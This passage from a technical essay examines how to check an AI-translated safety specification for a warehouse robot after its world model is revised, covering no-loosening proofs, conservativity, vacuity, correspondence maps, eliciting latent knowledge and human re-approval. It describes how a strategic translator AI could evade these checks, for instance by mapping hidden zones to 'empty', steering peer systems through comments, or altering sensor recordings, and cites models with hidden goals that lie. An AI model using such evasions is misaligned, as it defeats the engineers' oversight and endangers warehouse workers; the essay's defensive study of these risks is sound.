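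Even a perfect kernel can't establish that a definition means what people think. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large proof about quantum computation in which AI agents wrote all of the Lean code. A comparison tool confirmed that the final theorem matched a separately written target. People then audited the target, and every definition it relied on, to rule out weakened conclusions and unintended assumptions. A no-loosening obligation should need much less auditing. It is one line long and stays the same between revisions, and people have already approved P, so the only new material to audit is the revised states and c.

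### The warehouse loosenings and undecided states

The obligation catches the loose formula, as the solver's search shows, but not the loose map. Once "hidden" counts as "empty", P permits the counterpart of "hidden and fast", so the translator can give a valid proof, which every kernel will accept. The loose model also passes, because the obligation contains only P, Q and c, with no probabilities.

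A stricter treatment of undecided states can stop the loose map, depending on who writes the map. The old specification left hidden zones undecided, so a map written honestly gives them no counterpart. Whether the obligation then forbids them depends on its wording. As stated above, it requires a counterpart in P to exist, so it forbids every state that has none. The alternative wording "for every s′ in Q, if c(s′) = s, then s is in P" is equivalent when c is total, but it permits any state that the map leaves out, because the "if" is never satisfied for that state.

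The first version amounts to a rule that states without an old counterpart are forbidden until people decide otherwise. Engineers can record those decisions in a set D of approved new states, which goes into the trusted challenge, and require that

Q ⊆ c⁻¹(P) ∪ D

The table shows how the warehouse proposals fare.

| Proposal | Undecided states permitted | Undecided states forbidden | Forbidden, except that people have approved "hidden and slow" |
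|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious translation | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Loose formula | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Permits "hidden and fast"; hidden zones have no counterpart | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Permits "hidden and fast"; hidden zones count as "empty" | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Cautious translation in the loose model | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The default rule catches "hidden and fast" only if the hidden zone is left undecided. A translator that can assign counterparts itself will assign them to any undecided states that get in its way. It may therefore propose a counterpart, but someone else has to accept it before it enters c.

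The rule also has a drawback. Until people approve "hidden and slow", even the cautious translation fails, and a robot whose sensors are blocked has no permitted speed. The verifier will therefore reject any plan with too high a chance of entering a hidden zone. This is safe in theory, but it pressures people to approve something quickly.

Engineers can avoid some of these decisions by letting c return every old state that a revised state might correspond to. For hidden zones this gives the cautious translation, and people have to approve only the map. The obligation must then require that at least one such old state exists and that all of them lie in P. Without the first condition, a revised state with no corresponding old states would pass automatically.

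### New theorems in the old vocabulary

Logicians have an older test for whether enlarging a theory has disturbed the original. The larger theory passes if it is a *conservative extension*, meaning that it includes everything in the original and proves nothing new in the original vocabulary. Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter (2006), in *Did I Damage my Ontology?*, proposed this test for ontologies, which are formal dictionaries of a subject, such as medical terms, so that an editor who adds entries can check whether the existing ones have changed.

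In an example from Ghilardi and colleagues, a developer describes a web service that takes an integer and an array as inputs, and later adds that it also takes a user ID, which is neither an integer nor an array. The second theory is not a conservative extension of the first, because it rules out a service whose inputs are all integers or arrays, which the first allowed. Ghilardi and colleagues call the description of such a service a *witness* and give an algorithm that finds one, so that the developer can decide whether the change was intended.

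A revised theory can be a conservative extension of the old one and still loosen the specification, or be non-conservative without loosening it. Suppose the revised warehouse theory adds that an occupied zone contains a tagged worker or an untagged person, and then defines a new term, "permitted in the revised model", as "true of every state". This extension is conservative because defining a new term adds no theorems stated only in the old terms, however loose the definition is. Now suppose instead that the old theory didn't specify how long people stay in the zone, and the revised one adds that they always stay for at least two time steps. This is a new theorem about the old variable "occupied", so the extension isn't conservative, but nothing becomes looser if the translator proposes the cautious Q.

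Full conservativity can also be the wrong requirement. Suppose the old model assumed that an automatic brake slows the robot in the same step as somebody enters the zone, but measurements show that braking takes a step longer. The revised model should then imply that the robot can be fast in an occupied zone. This is a new theorem in the old vocabulary, where the mistake was, so the revision isn't conservative. It isn't an extension either, because it has to drop the old assumption about the brake, so a rule that allowed only conservative extensions would prevent the correction.

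Ghilardi and colleagues accept that people sometimes intend a non-conservative change, so they also study a version of the test that protects only a chosen part of the vocabulary. Engineers could, for example, protect the terms that define who counts as a person and review any other new theorems. This would flag a revised model in which the zone is always empty, but it would miss one in which no untagged person ever enters, because "untagged" isn't in the old vocabulary.

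Conservativity is also much harder to check than the no-loosening obligation, because it concerns every statement that the old vocabulary can express, while the obligation is a single statement. Most of what researchers know about the difficulty comes from description logics, the languages used to write ontologies. The table combines results from Ghilardi and colleagues, *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics* (Lutz, Walther and Wolter, 2007), and *Conservative Extensions in the Lightweight Description Logic EL* (Lutz and Wolter, 2007). "Exponential" means that the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the theories, and "doubly exponential" means that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

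| Logic | Does one given statement follow? | Is the extension conservative? |
|---|---|---|
| EL, used for large medical vocabularies | Polynomial | Exponential |
| ALC, which adds "not" | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| ALCQI, which adds counting and inverse relations | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| ALCQIO, which adds names for individuals | Decidable, but harder than in ALCQI as far as anyone knows | Undecidable |

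The last row means that no algorithm can settle every case in OWL-DL, a standard language for web ontologies, because OWL-DL includes ALCQIO. Names for individuals make the problem harder even without counting. *Separating Data Examples by Description Logic Concepts with Restricted Signatures* (2021) proves that adding a single name to ALC makes the problem at least triply exponential. According to *Conservative Extensions in Guarded and Two-Variable Fragments* (2017), conservativity is undecidable for every fragment of first-order logic that contains all two-variable formulas.

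These are worst cases, and a small revision may be manageable. For ALC, Ghilardi and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is doubly exponential in the size of the addition but only singly exponential in the size of the original theory. The answer also depends on what the language can express. Lutz, Walther and Wolter give the example of an ontology that adds two different subjects to an introductory computing course. The course can then no longer have "at most one subject", but this is a new theorem only in a language that can express numerical limits. A stronger definition avoids this dependence by requiring that every situation the old theory allows can be filled in with the new details. But Lutz and Wolter prove that checking this requirement is undecidable even in EL.

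### Which old certificates survive

The robot's old safety certificate may no longer hold even if the translated specification is no looser than the original. The certificate is a proof that a particular policy stays inside P in the old model. If a revision only adds facts, every old proof remains valid, whether or not the extension is conservative. A certificate fails when a revision withdraws something its proof used.

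For the policy to stay inside c⁻¹(P) in the revised model, it is enough that the old model is a sound abstraction of the new one, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, and so allows every step that the new one can take:

if the revised model allows a step from s′ to t′, then the old model allows a step from c(s′) to c(t′)

Any sequence of states the robot can go through in the revised model then corresponds to a sequence in the old model. The certificate covers all of those old sequences, so every state in the revised sequence has a counterpart in P. The argument holds only if the map is total, both models have the same actions, and the robot treats all refinements of an old state alike.

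When the models contain probabilities, engineers add up the new probabilities for all refinements of each old state and check that the old model allowed the total. If the old model gave a 1 to 5 per cent chance that the zone becomes occupied, the revised chances for tagged workers and untagged people must also add up to between 1 and 5 per cent. The old lower bound on the policy's safety then still holds.

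This works well when a revision only splits a state or narrows a range. It usually fails when the old model was wrong, because people typically discover the error when the world does something the model excluded. In the brake example, the revised model allows "empty and fast" to be followed by "occupied and fast", which the old model ruled out. The robot therefore needs a new certificate even if the translation is perfect.

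If the error is rare, a weaker guarantee still holds. Suppose the old certificate guarantees the robot at least a 99.9 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps safely, and the revised model departs from the old one with a probability of at most 0.0001 in each step. The chance of at least one departure over the 1,000 steps is at most about 9.5 per cent. Even if every departure led to a violation, the robot would still have at least a 90.4 per cent chance of staying safe, though probably nobody would have approved a guarantee that weak.

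An old certificate can also fail because people have tightened the specification. The no-loosening obligation requires Q to lie inside c⁻¹(P), but the old certificate shows only that the robot stays inside c⁻¹(P), not that it stays inside Q. If people decide that the robot must stop for untagged visitors, Q becomes smaller, and a robot that only slows down no longer complies. ARIA's hope that a changed component would need only incremental changes to the proofs is therefore realistic for only some revisions.

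### Events, thresholds and probabilities

A probabilistic specification has more parts for the translator to work with. For example, suppose the original requires a probability of at least 0.999 that the robot gets through a shift without going fast in an occupied zone. This specification has an *event* (getting through the shift without a violation), a threshold (0.999), and probabilities that come from the world model.

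A translation can loosen a requirement without changing its number, by changing what the number applies to. For example, it might change a required 99.9 per cent chance of no violations "per shift" to "per entry". If a shift has 100 entries and violations are independent, a robot that exactly meets the new requirement has only about a 90.5 per cent chance of completing a shift without a violation. Time steps can cause the same problem. If a rule requires the robot to slow down within ten steps, and the revised model lengthens each step from a tenth of a second to a second, keeping the number ten gives the robot ten times as long.

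To rule this out, the translator has to prove a claim about whole histories instead of single states. Let E be the set of histories in the old model that count as safe, and E′ the corresponding set in the revised model. The translator must prove that every history in E′ corresponds to one in E, and that the new threshold τ′ is at least the old threshold τ. Any policy that achieves E′ with probability τ′ then achieves E with probability at least τ, as measured in the revised model. If the two models use different time steps, the correspondence must match histories by clock time instead of step count.

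Comparing thresholds is simple when the rule contains only one, but harder when the threshold sits inside a larger rule. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that specifications could use probabilistic temporal logic, which allows rules such as "if there is at least a 10 per cent chance that somebody is about to enter, go slowly". Raising that threshold to 20 per cent loosens the rule, because the robot has to slow down less often. A reviewer who remembered only that higher thresholds are stricter would approve the change. A machine-checked proof of the obligation for the whole rule avoids this mistake.

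The probabilities are the hardest to protect, because a better model ought to have different ones. Engineers can at least have a program report where the revised model has dropped possibilities that the old one included. If the old model allowed a 1 to 5 per cent chance that the zone becomes occupied, and the revised one allows only exactly 1 per cent, they should ask what evidence justified the change. But if the revised model keeps the 1 to 5 per cent range and assigns all of it to tagged workers, the program reports nothing, because the total is unchanged.

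### Vacuous and contradictory specifications

The obligation limits only what Q permits, so a translator can satisfy it with a Q that permits nothing. The verifier will then find that no policy passes, which is inconvenient but harmless. Contradictions are more dangerous. A theorem about the warehouse usually begins with assumptions, such as "for every warehouse in which the sensors detect everybody". If the revised model adds that somebody is standing undetected behind a shelf, no warehouse fits the assumptions, so every statement about such warehouses is true, including the no-loosening obligation and any safety theorem.

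Comparator's restriction on axioms won't catch contradictory assumptions, because an assumption inside a statement isn't an axiom. A simple remedy is to make the translator construct one complete example of a world that satisfies all the assumptions and have the kernel check it. If the assumptions contradict each other, no such example exists.

A system can also satisfy a consistent specification trivially. "Every request eventually receives a reply" is true of a system in which nobody ever makes a request. Hardware engineers ran into this problem long ago, and Beer and colleagues published a method for detecting it in 2001. The method replaces part of the specification with something as demanding as possible and verifies the system again. If the system still passes, the replaced part made no difference. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2003) gave a stronger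 definition, which requires every part of the specification to affect the result.

This kind of check can expose the loose model, but the no-loosening obligation cannot. For example, the check can replace "the robot is slow" with "false" in the rule "if an untagged person is present, the robot is slow". The new rule can hold only if no untagged person is ever present. It holds in the loose model, so the check shows that the robot's certificate does not depend on the requirement to go slowly.

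Engineers can run some checks on a specification before they have a robot to verify. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues start with the most basic checks, that something satisfies the specification and that something violates it. They then define a specification as *inherently vacuous* if some part of it could be replaced by anything without changing what the whole means. Their example is "if busy, a grant eventually follows; if not busy, a grant eventually follows", where "busy" is irrelevant. For rules in linear temporal logic, a standard language for behaviour over time, they prove that detecting inherent vacuity takes no more than polynomial memory, the same limit as for checking that a rule can be satisfied.

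Engineers can make a translator prove that its specification forbids something that can happen in the revised model by asking for a *violating witness*, a policy and a course of events in that model that break the specification. The specification "true" has no such witness. One witness for the whole specification isn't enough, because driving fast past a tagged worker violates even the loose formula. Engineers should ask for a witness for each refinement of each state that the original specification forbade. The loose formula then has no witness for "untagged and fast" because it permits that state, and the loose model has none because no course of events leads there.

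A strategic translator can get around both the vacuity check and the witness by making untagged people very rare instead of impossible. If an untagged person is present at one entry in a million in the revised model, the rule about them still makes a difference and the witness exists. But a robot that never slows down for them has only about a 0.01 per cent chance of a violation in a hundred entries, so it meets a threshold of 99.9 per cent. Engineers can prevent this by requiring that each witness reach its violation with some minimum probability, or that a robot known to be dangerous fail verification in the revised model. The minimum probability or the choice of dangerous robot has to come from evidence about the warehouse that the translator didn't supply.

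## Checking the correspondence between old and new variables

A no-loosening proof is only as reliable as the correspondence map c it relies on. For example, if c counts hidden zones as "empty", the robot can drive fast through them even though the formula hasn't changed. This choice takes one line and looks like a description of the warehouse rather than a decision about safety. Engineers therefore need evidence for the map from a source other than the translator, such as the structure of the two world models or the warehouse itself.

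### Letting the two models fix the map

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* was the first systematic attempt to derive the map from the models. His agent has a utility function, which scores each state, instead of a permitted set. He treats each model as a machine with a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the machine moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation whose probability depends on the new state.

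De Blanc looks for a map φ from revised states to old ones, which may return a probability for each old state instead of picking one. He also looks for a map back, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. With a good pair of maps, one can predict an action's effect in the revised model by converting the revised state with φ, applying the old model's transition, and converting the result back with φ⁻¹. This prediction should match the revised model's own. The same should work in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of observations should also match.

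He measures any mismatch by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes, this is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

It is zero when p and q are identical, grows when q gives too little probability to outcomes that are common under p, and is infinite when q rules out something that p allows. Let T₀ᵃ and T₁ᵃ be the old and revised transition probabilities for action a, and A₀ and A₁ the observation probabilities. The best maps minimise

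Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where each D adds up the divergences for all starting states. The names of the states play no part, which is attractive when nobody trusts the translator. Calling a state "empty" does nothing for its score.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent can move left or right and see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search that improved random maps step by step found several different solutions. The best of ten runs matched each end with the corresponding old end, the second cell with the old second cell, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third cells. The right-hand cell therefore still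 has a utility of 1 and the others have 0, as most people would expect.

The maps also nearly recover an old state after translating it into the new corridor and back. The ends return exactly, and each inner cell returns to itself with a probability of about 0.85. In the other direction, the second and fourth cells return to themselves with a probability of 0.715, but the middle cell does so with a probability of only 0.276, because the old corridor had no middle cell.

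That doesn't matter for a goal at the end of the corridor, but it could matter for a safety specification. Suppose the old specification forbade the second cell and permitted the third. The middle cell would then be forbidden with probability of about one half, and averaging utilities would treat it as half acceptable. The cautious rule, which permits a state only if the old specification permits all its possible counterparts, would forbid it.

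### What the structure leaves open

De Blanc's criterion would probably favour the loose map in the warehouse. Suppose that in the old model, the sensors report 99 per cent of empty zones and 5 per cent of occupied zones as empty. When a shelf blocks their view of a zone, they always report it as empty. The table shows how much each possible counterpart of "hidden" adds to the part of the criterion that compares the revised model's observations with the old model's.

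| Counterpart of "hidden" | Old model's probability of "nobody detected" | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Empty with probability 0.8, occupied with probability 0.2 | 0.802 | 0.22 |
| Occupied | 0.05 | 3.00 |

Even if one in five hidden zones contains somebody, the accurate mixture in the second row scores worse than "empty". The criterion scores a map by how well it matches the sensor readings, which are the same for a blocked view as for an empty zone.

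Transitions can sometimes correct this. When somebody walks behind the shelf, the loose map shows the zone changing from occupied to empty, although nobody has left. The old warehouse model would give that sequence a low probability, and the loose map would score worse, if the model included the door, but it doesn't.

De Blanc considers avoiding translation altogether by defining the agent's goal in terms of its sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this because people care about the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy for it.

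Symmetry can also let a wrong map score as well as the correct one. Suppose the warehouse has two doors that open at random and equally often, and the robot's sensors can't tell which one is open. The robot must stop when the visitors' door is open but not when the staff door is. A map that swaps the doors preserves every transition and observation, so it gets the same score as the correct map, but it makes the robot stop for the wrong door.

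If several maps are locally optimal, a translator can also run the search many times and report whichever acceptable-looking map restricts the robot least. Engineers can check the score of the map they receive, but they can't easily tell whether a better one exists. De Blanc says the method is not computationally tractable for large models. A model with twenty yes-or-no variables has about a million states, so a table for a map between two such models would have about a trillion entries. He also assumes that the sensors stay the same and lists new sensors as an open problem, but the tag readers that prompted the warehouse revision were new sensors.

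A learned model may lack the variable that a specification refers to. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes agents that learn a model of their environment and then match descriptions in their utility function to parts of that model. In one example, the environment has three yes-or-no variables, the agent observes two of them, and the utility function refers to "the environment variable that is not observed". The description works because exactly one variable fits. Hibbard notes that a learned model might contain no such variable, or several, in which case the agent might fail or keep learning until something fits. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that match, though what a description matches could change as the agent learns.

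An AI system that extends a model of a warehouse might never form a variable for "person". It might have one variable for tags and another for warm moving objects, neither of which exactly matches "person". A translator under pressure to produce a mapping would probably choose the closer of the two, even though the correct answer is that the old term has no counterpart yet.

Hibbard's main result suggests another reason to care about which variable is chosen. His example agent can overwrite its own observations, but he proves that it won't, because its utility depends on a hidden variable that it needs to estimate accurately. The loose warehouse map would create the opposite incentive, because if hidden zones count as empty, a planner that minimises travel time gains from parking a trolley in front of a sensor.

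### What is true and what people would believe

The two readings of "hidden" are an instance of a much-discussed problem set out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system learns to predict what cameras will show, and a planner uses its predictions to choose actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine when it isn't. The prediction system may represent the tampering internally, because this helps it predict the images. The problem is to train a *reporter*, an added component that answers questions about what is actually happening.

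People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they can judge. A *direct translator* answers according to what is true in the AI system's model. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the camera images. Both give the same answers wherever people can check, so the training doesn't distinguish between them. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's.

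A correspondence map can have the same fault. Staff watching the old sensor display are nearly always right about whether a visible zone is empty. They would also call a hidden zone "empty", though somebody may be there. A translator that maps "hidden" to "empty" may have learned to predict the staff's beliefs instead of translating the facts.

The problem is worse here than in its usual statement, because the old records wrongly list blocked views as "empty". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable agent that the training produces will imitate the evaluator. Labelling a view "empty" whenever the shelf blocks it is a very learnable pattern.

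Correct training labels help, but they don't guarantee honesty. Friedl and colleagues also consider an evaluator that is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside training. If the training method has no preference among equally capable agents, it may still produce one that imitates the evaluator. The theorem shows that this is possible, not that it is likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that inspect the agent's internal workings. It also assumes that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so it doesn't cover the mismatch that a correspondence map has to bridge. Dropping that assumption presumably wouldn't make honesty easier to guarantee.

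In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions that would work in the worst case, acknowledging in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the troublesome cases might or might not arise in practice. The center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals, and several of these counterexamples involve changes of model.

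One family of proposals trains a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors, in the hope that an honest reporter needs only a small update each time to stay honest. A series of world-model revisions, each with a map to the previous version, would work similarly. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor may acquire an entirely new way of representing things. It may then be simpler for the reporter to add a guess at people's beliefs for the new part than to translate that part honestly. The map could stay accurate for every zone the old model described and still be wrong about hidden ones.

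Another proposal penalises a reporter whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed. For example, a person who steps behind a shelf has barely moved, but under the loose map the zone goes from "occupied" to "empty". The Center's counterexample is a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change to the predictor but a large change to the world it describes. The check looks useful for hand-written warehouse models, which avoid this problem because engineers can define a small change as a short distance on the floor.

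### Results since 2022

Some researchers look for the truth inside the AI system instead of in its answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) describes the aim as finding patterns in a system's internal activity that robustly point to the truth. *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes tests of lie detection on eight models with hidden goals, which sometimes lied in pursuit of those goals. With each method set to wrongly flag 2 per cent of honest answers, a second model that reads internal activity caught a median of 43 per cent of the lies, a simpler classifier caught 40 per cent, and asking the model whether it had answered truthfully caught 39 per cent. Detection at these rates makes lying risky, but it isn't enough to certify a map between old and new variables, because each method typically missed more than half of the lies.

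Another approach trains the model to answer as if a better judge were evaluating it. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small language model for agreeing with users about one-digit sums, often even when the sums were wrong. Each training example included a label for how readily the evaluator would reward agreement. The final test used a label for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, which the model had never seen in training. The model accepted wrong sums 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without labels. However, three of the nine training runs failed to produce the improvement.

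For a translator, the labels could distinguish "judged from the sensor display" from "judged after somebody walked over and looked". The Alignment Research Center had already objected that the simplest way for a model to fit such labels may be to learn what process produced each labelled answer, and that it could then behave badly when given a label that no real process produced.

There are also new reasons to distrust a map that merely fits well. When the world model is a neural network, it has no named variables, so the map has to connect patterns of activity to old terms. Researchers often test such a map by *intervention*, which means replacing one internal value with the value from another input and checking whether the output changes as the simpler description predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions,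 a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their maps passed the intervention test perfectly on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The proof guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it will work on new inputs.

Restricting the map to linear ones doesn't fully solve this. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from English grammar. A competent language model chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural, regardless of gender. But one direction in its internal activity may distinguish men from women, and another may control the verb. A map can combine the two, so that changing the "gender" value changes the verb. The map then passes the intervention test, even though the model never used gender to choose the verb. Sutter and colleagues found such false features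 in practice, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A map could join "person present" to unrelated parts of a neural world model in the same way, so passing an intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for a good map.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a correct map between old and new variables is certain to exist. Suppose two modellers agree on the probabilities of two observations, such as a camera image and a pressure mat reading. Each modeller explains the connection between them with a hidden variable that makes the two observations independent once it is known. The old modeller's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the new modeller's, whatever the new modeller chooses, exactly when each observation alone determines the old variable. The condition is necessary because the new modeller could choose the camera image itself, or the mat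 reading, as the hidden variable.

The result also holds approximately. If each observation leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the old variable, the new variable leaves at most 2ε. For example, a sensor that is wrong about 1 per cent of the time leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether someone is in a visible zone, so the new variable leaves no more than 0.16. If a shelf blocks both sensors and one hidden zone in five is occupied, each sensor leaves 0.72 bits. The bound is then 1.44 bits, which is useless because a yes-or-no question has at most one bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair coin toss.

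So "occupied" carries over reliably where two separate instruments can each detect a person, but the guarantee fails where the old sensors could not detect one. Wentworth and Lorell also say that someone still has to do the hard work of finding out which word refers to which variable. Their theorem shows that a correct map exists, but the translator may still submit a different one.

### Comparing maps from several systems

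Engineers can ask several AI systems to each propose a map without seeing the others' answers. They then permit a revised state only if every proposed map matches it to a permitted old state, and people decide any state on which the maps disagree. If even one system leaves "hidden" undecided, that is enough to block the loose map.

Comparing several systems' translations is a good defence against one translator's mistakes. If each of three systems independently has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking "hidden" for "empty", all three will do so only once in a thousand cases. But if the old documents cause every system to make the same mistake in 5 per cent of cases, adding more systems will never bring the risk below 5 per cent. The Alignment Research Center objects similarly to choosing reporters that agree with one another, because if training tends to produce human simulators, they will agree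 too.

The number of false alarms is manageable. If each of five systems wrongly flags 2 per cent of 200 new states, people have to review about 19 states.

A strategic translator could pass only by controlling the other systems or what they read. Controlling what they read is easier if the translator wrote the revised model, because it then also wrote the descriptions of the new variables. A comment such as "hidden: no occupant detected" could steer every system towards "empty". Engineers should therefore give the other systems the sensor manuals, floor plans and raw recordings, but not the translator's comments.

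### Predictions on shared observations

Both world models predict sensor readings, so engineers can compare the predictions with recordings. They can also test the map by converting a revised state into its old counterpart, using the old model to predict the next sensor readings, and comparing those with the recordings. This exposes many honest mistakes. For example, if the map confused "tagged" with "empty", the old model would predict that the sensors detect nobody where they detect a worker.

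A strategic translator can pass the simplest version of the check for hidden zones without controlling anything, because the sensors detect nobody whether or not somebody is there. The engineers therefore need recordings from the moment when the view clears. If "hidden" really means "empty", moving the shelf should reveal a person only about as often as an empty zone becomes occupied from one moment to the next, say 2 per cent of the time. If one hidden zone in five is occupied, 20 such moments will reveal about four people. At a rate of 2 per cent, the chance of seeing four or more is about 6 in 10,000, so a small number of recordings can provide strong evidence against the loose map. The recordings must not favour moments when the zone happens to be clear, as they would if staff moved shelves only after everybody had left.

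To pass this version, a translator would have to choose the recordings or alter them. Altering one sensor's data usually makes it inconsistent with the other sensors' data, but consistent changes across all the sensors are much harder to detect. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reports tests on sensors that count pedestrians. When an attacker made the false readings agree across sensors, every detector that looked only for statistical irregularities did much worse. All the methods were also slow to detect a false trend that grew over thirty days, because in any single hour it was smaller than the normal variation. The translator should therefore have no write access to the recordings, and the engineers should keep a copy from before the revision began.

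### Dangerous states with too little probability

Data can also expose a loose model, in which the formula and the map are right but the world model assigns too low a probability to a dangerous state. If the model assigns untagged people a probability of zero, one confirmed sighting of such a person refutes it, and the mismatch measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite.

A small positive probability is harder to refute than a probability of zero. Suppose an untagged person is present on one entry in a hundred, but the model's estimate is one in 10,000. After about 190 entries, the data will typically favour the true rate over the model's by a factor of a thousand. If the true rate is one in 10,000 and the model's estimate is one in a million, the same degree of evidence takes about 19,000 entries. The model's estimate is too low by a factor of a hundred in both cases, but detecting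 the error takes about a hundred times as many entries when the event is a hundred times rarer.

A clean record also cannot easily prove that a state is rare enough to ignore. As with agreeing scenarios, n clean entries show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. Suppose the specification requires a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through a shift of 100 entries without a violation, and the robot never slows down for untagged people. Untagged people must then be present on fewer than about one entry in 100,000. To show that from data alone, the engineers would need 300,000 clean entries, or about eight years of daily shifts.

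This suggests requiring the revised model's range of probabilities to extend at least to the upper limit that the data support. With 1,000 clean entries, the range must include 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a robot that ignores untagged people has a 26 per cent chance of at least one violation in a shift, so it fails verification. The translator can't simply assert a lower limit and has to wait for more data to support one.

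The rule works only if the entries are relevant. The old warehouse admitted no visitors, so its logs contain no untagged people however far back they go, and the count has to restart on the day visitors arrive. The count should also include only entries from routes the robot will use. A strategic translator could then pass only by controlling which entries count or how the system classifies them, for instance by recording each untagged person as a faulty tag. Someone other than the translator should therefore check a sample of the supposed faults against video.

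### Measuring the disputed cases

When the maps disagree about hidden zones, the most direct test is to send a person or a temporary camera to look at them at random times. If one in five hidden zones is occupied, 14 checks have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one person. Showing that fewer than 1 per cent are occupied takes about 300 checks that find nobody.

A strategic translator would have to control the place being measured, the instruments, or the choice of when to measure. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) analyses interference with the place itself. A landowner earns credits for carbon stored in soil, and can dry the soil before the measurement to change the readings. If θ is the true carbon content, s the amount of interference and αᵢ the sensitivity of sensor i to it, the average reading of that sensor is

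θ + αᵢs

Two sensors with different sensitivities give two equations for two unknowns, so the engineers can work out both the interference and the carbon content. Suppose one unit of drying raises the first reading by 1 and the second by 3. A difference of 4 between the readings then suggests two units of drying, apart from random error. If drying affects both sensors equally, the engineers can't detect it by comparing the readings.

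In the warehouse, this favours using different kinds of instrument. A trolley in front of a camera doesn't affect a pressure mat, so their readings will disagree whenever somebody stands behind the trolley. But the guarantee in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles* doesn't cover tampering with individual reports. Each altered report adds another unknown, and a single round of readings then can't determine them all. A translator with access to the computer that collects the readings could make the camera and mat readings consistent with any account it chose.

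The Alignment Research Center describes an extreme case in which no later action would reveal the tampering, because a convincing simulation has replaced everything that people can see and do. That is a reasonable worst case for a very powerful AI system, but a translator that only outputs a text file can't fake what an engineer sees on a warehouse floor. Physical measurement is therefore the hardest of the three tests for a strategic translator to cheat, as long as the translator doesn't also run the robots, the cameras or the schedule of checks. If its map fails and it submits another, the engineers should draw new times and places for the measurements.

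Measurement can settle only questions of fact, such as how often somebody stands in a hidden zone. People have to decide what they meant by "empty" and how small a chance of hitting somebody is acceptable.

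## Human re-approval of the translated specification

*Re-approval* is the decision by the people accountable for the warehouse to accept the translated specification before anyone verifies a system against it. The protection it provides depends on what material those people see and who prepared that material.

### What people can be asked to approve

The most complete option is for people to approve the whole formula and the definitions it relies on. In the warehouse example, the formula is short: "never fast when a tagged worker or an untagged person is present, or when the zone is hidden". A specification for a real site might run to hundreds of lines.

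Software reviewers usually read only the difference from the previous version. That works poorly here, because a revision that changes the variables changes nearly every line of the specification, even where the meaning stays the same. A list of the situations whose verdict has changed would be more useful. But computing that list requires the correspondence map, and if the map counts hidden zones as "empty", the list will omit them.

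A plain-language account is easier to read than either but more prone to error. The narrowest option is to ask people to judge only the cases that the old specification doesn't settle. The other verdicts carry over once engineers have accepted the map and a machine has proved the no-loosening obligation. In the warehouse, this leaves the two hidden states. The robot may go slowly whether or not somebody is there, so people only need to decide whether it may drive fast into a zone that its sensors can't see.

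| Object of approval | What the reviewer sees in the warehouse | What a careful reviewer could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole formula | One rule and the definitions of its terms | A world model in which untagged people never appear |
| Difference from the old version | A list of changed verdicts | A hidden zone that the map counts as "empty" |
| Plain-language account | "The robot slows down for people" | Whatever the account leaves out |
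| Verdicts on unsettled cases | One question about hidden zones | A case that the map wrongly treats as settled |

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a system that relies mainly on such verdicts. A user who can't write temporal logic labels example runs as acceptable or unacceptable and, when able, answers questions in ordinary language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it, so the system can start from millions of candidates. The system assumes that users already know what behaviour they want. That may be false for hidden zones, since nobody had thought about them before the revision, so the reviewer has to make a decision instead of recalling one.

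### Why a specification might be easier to check than a plan

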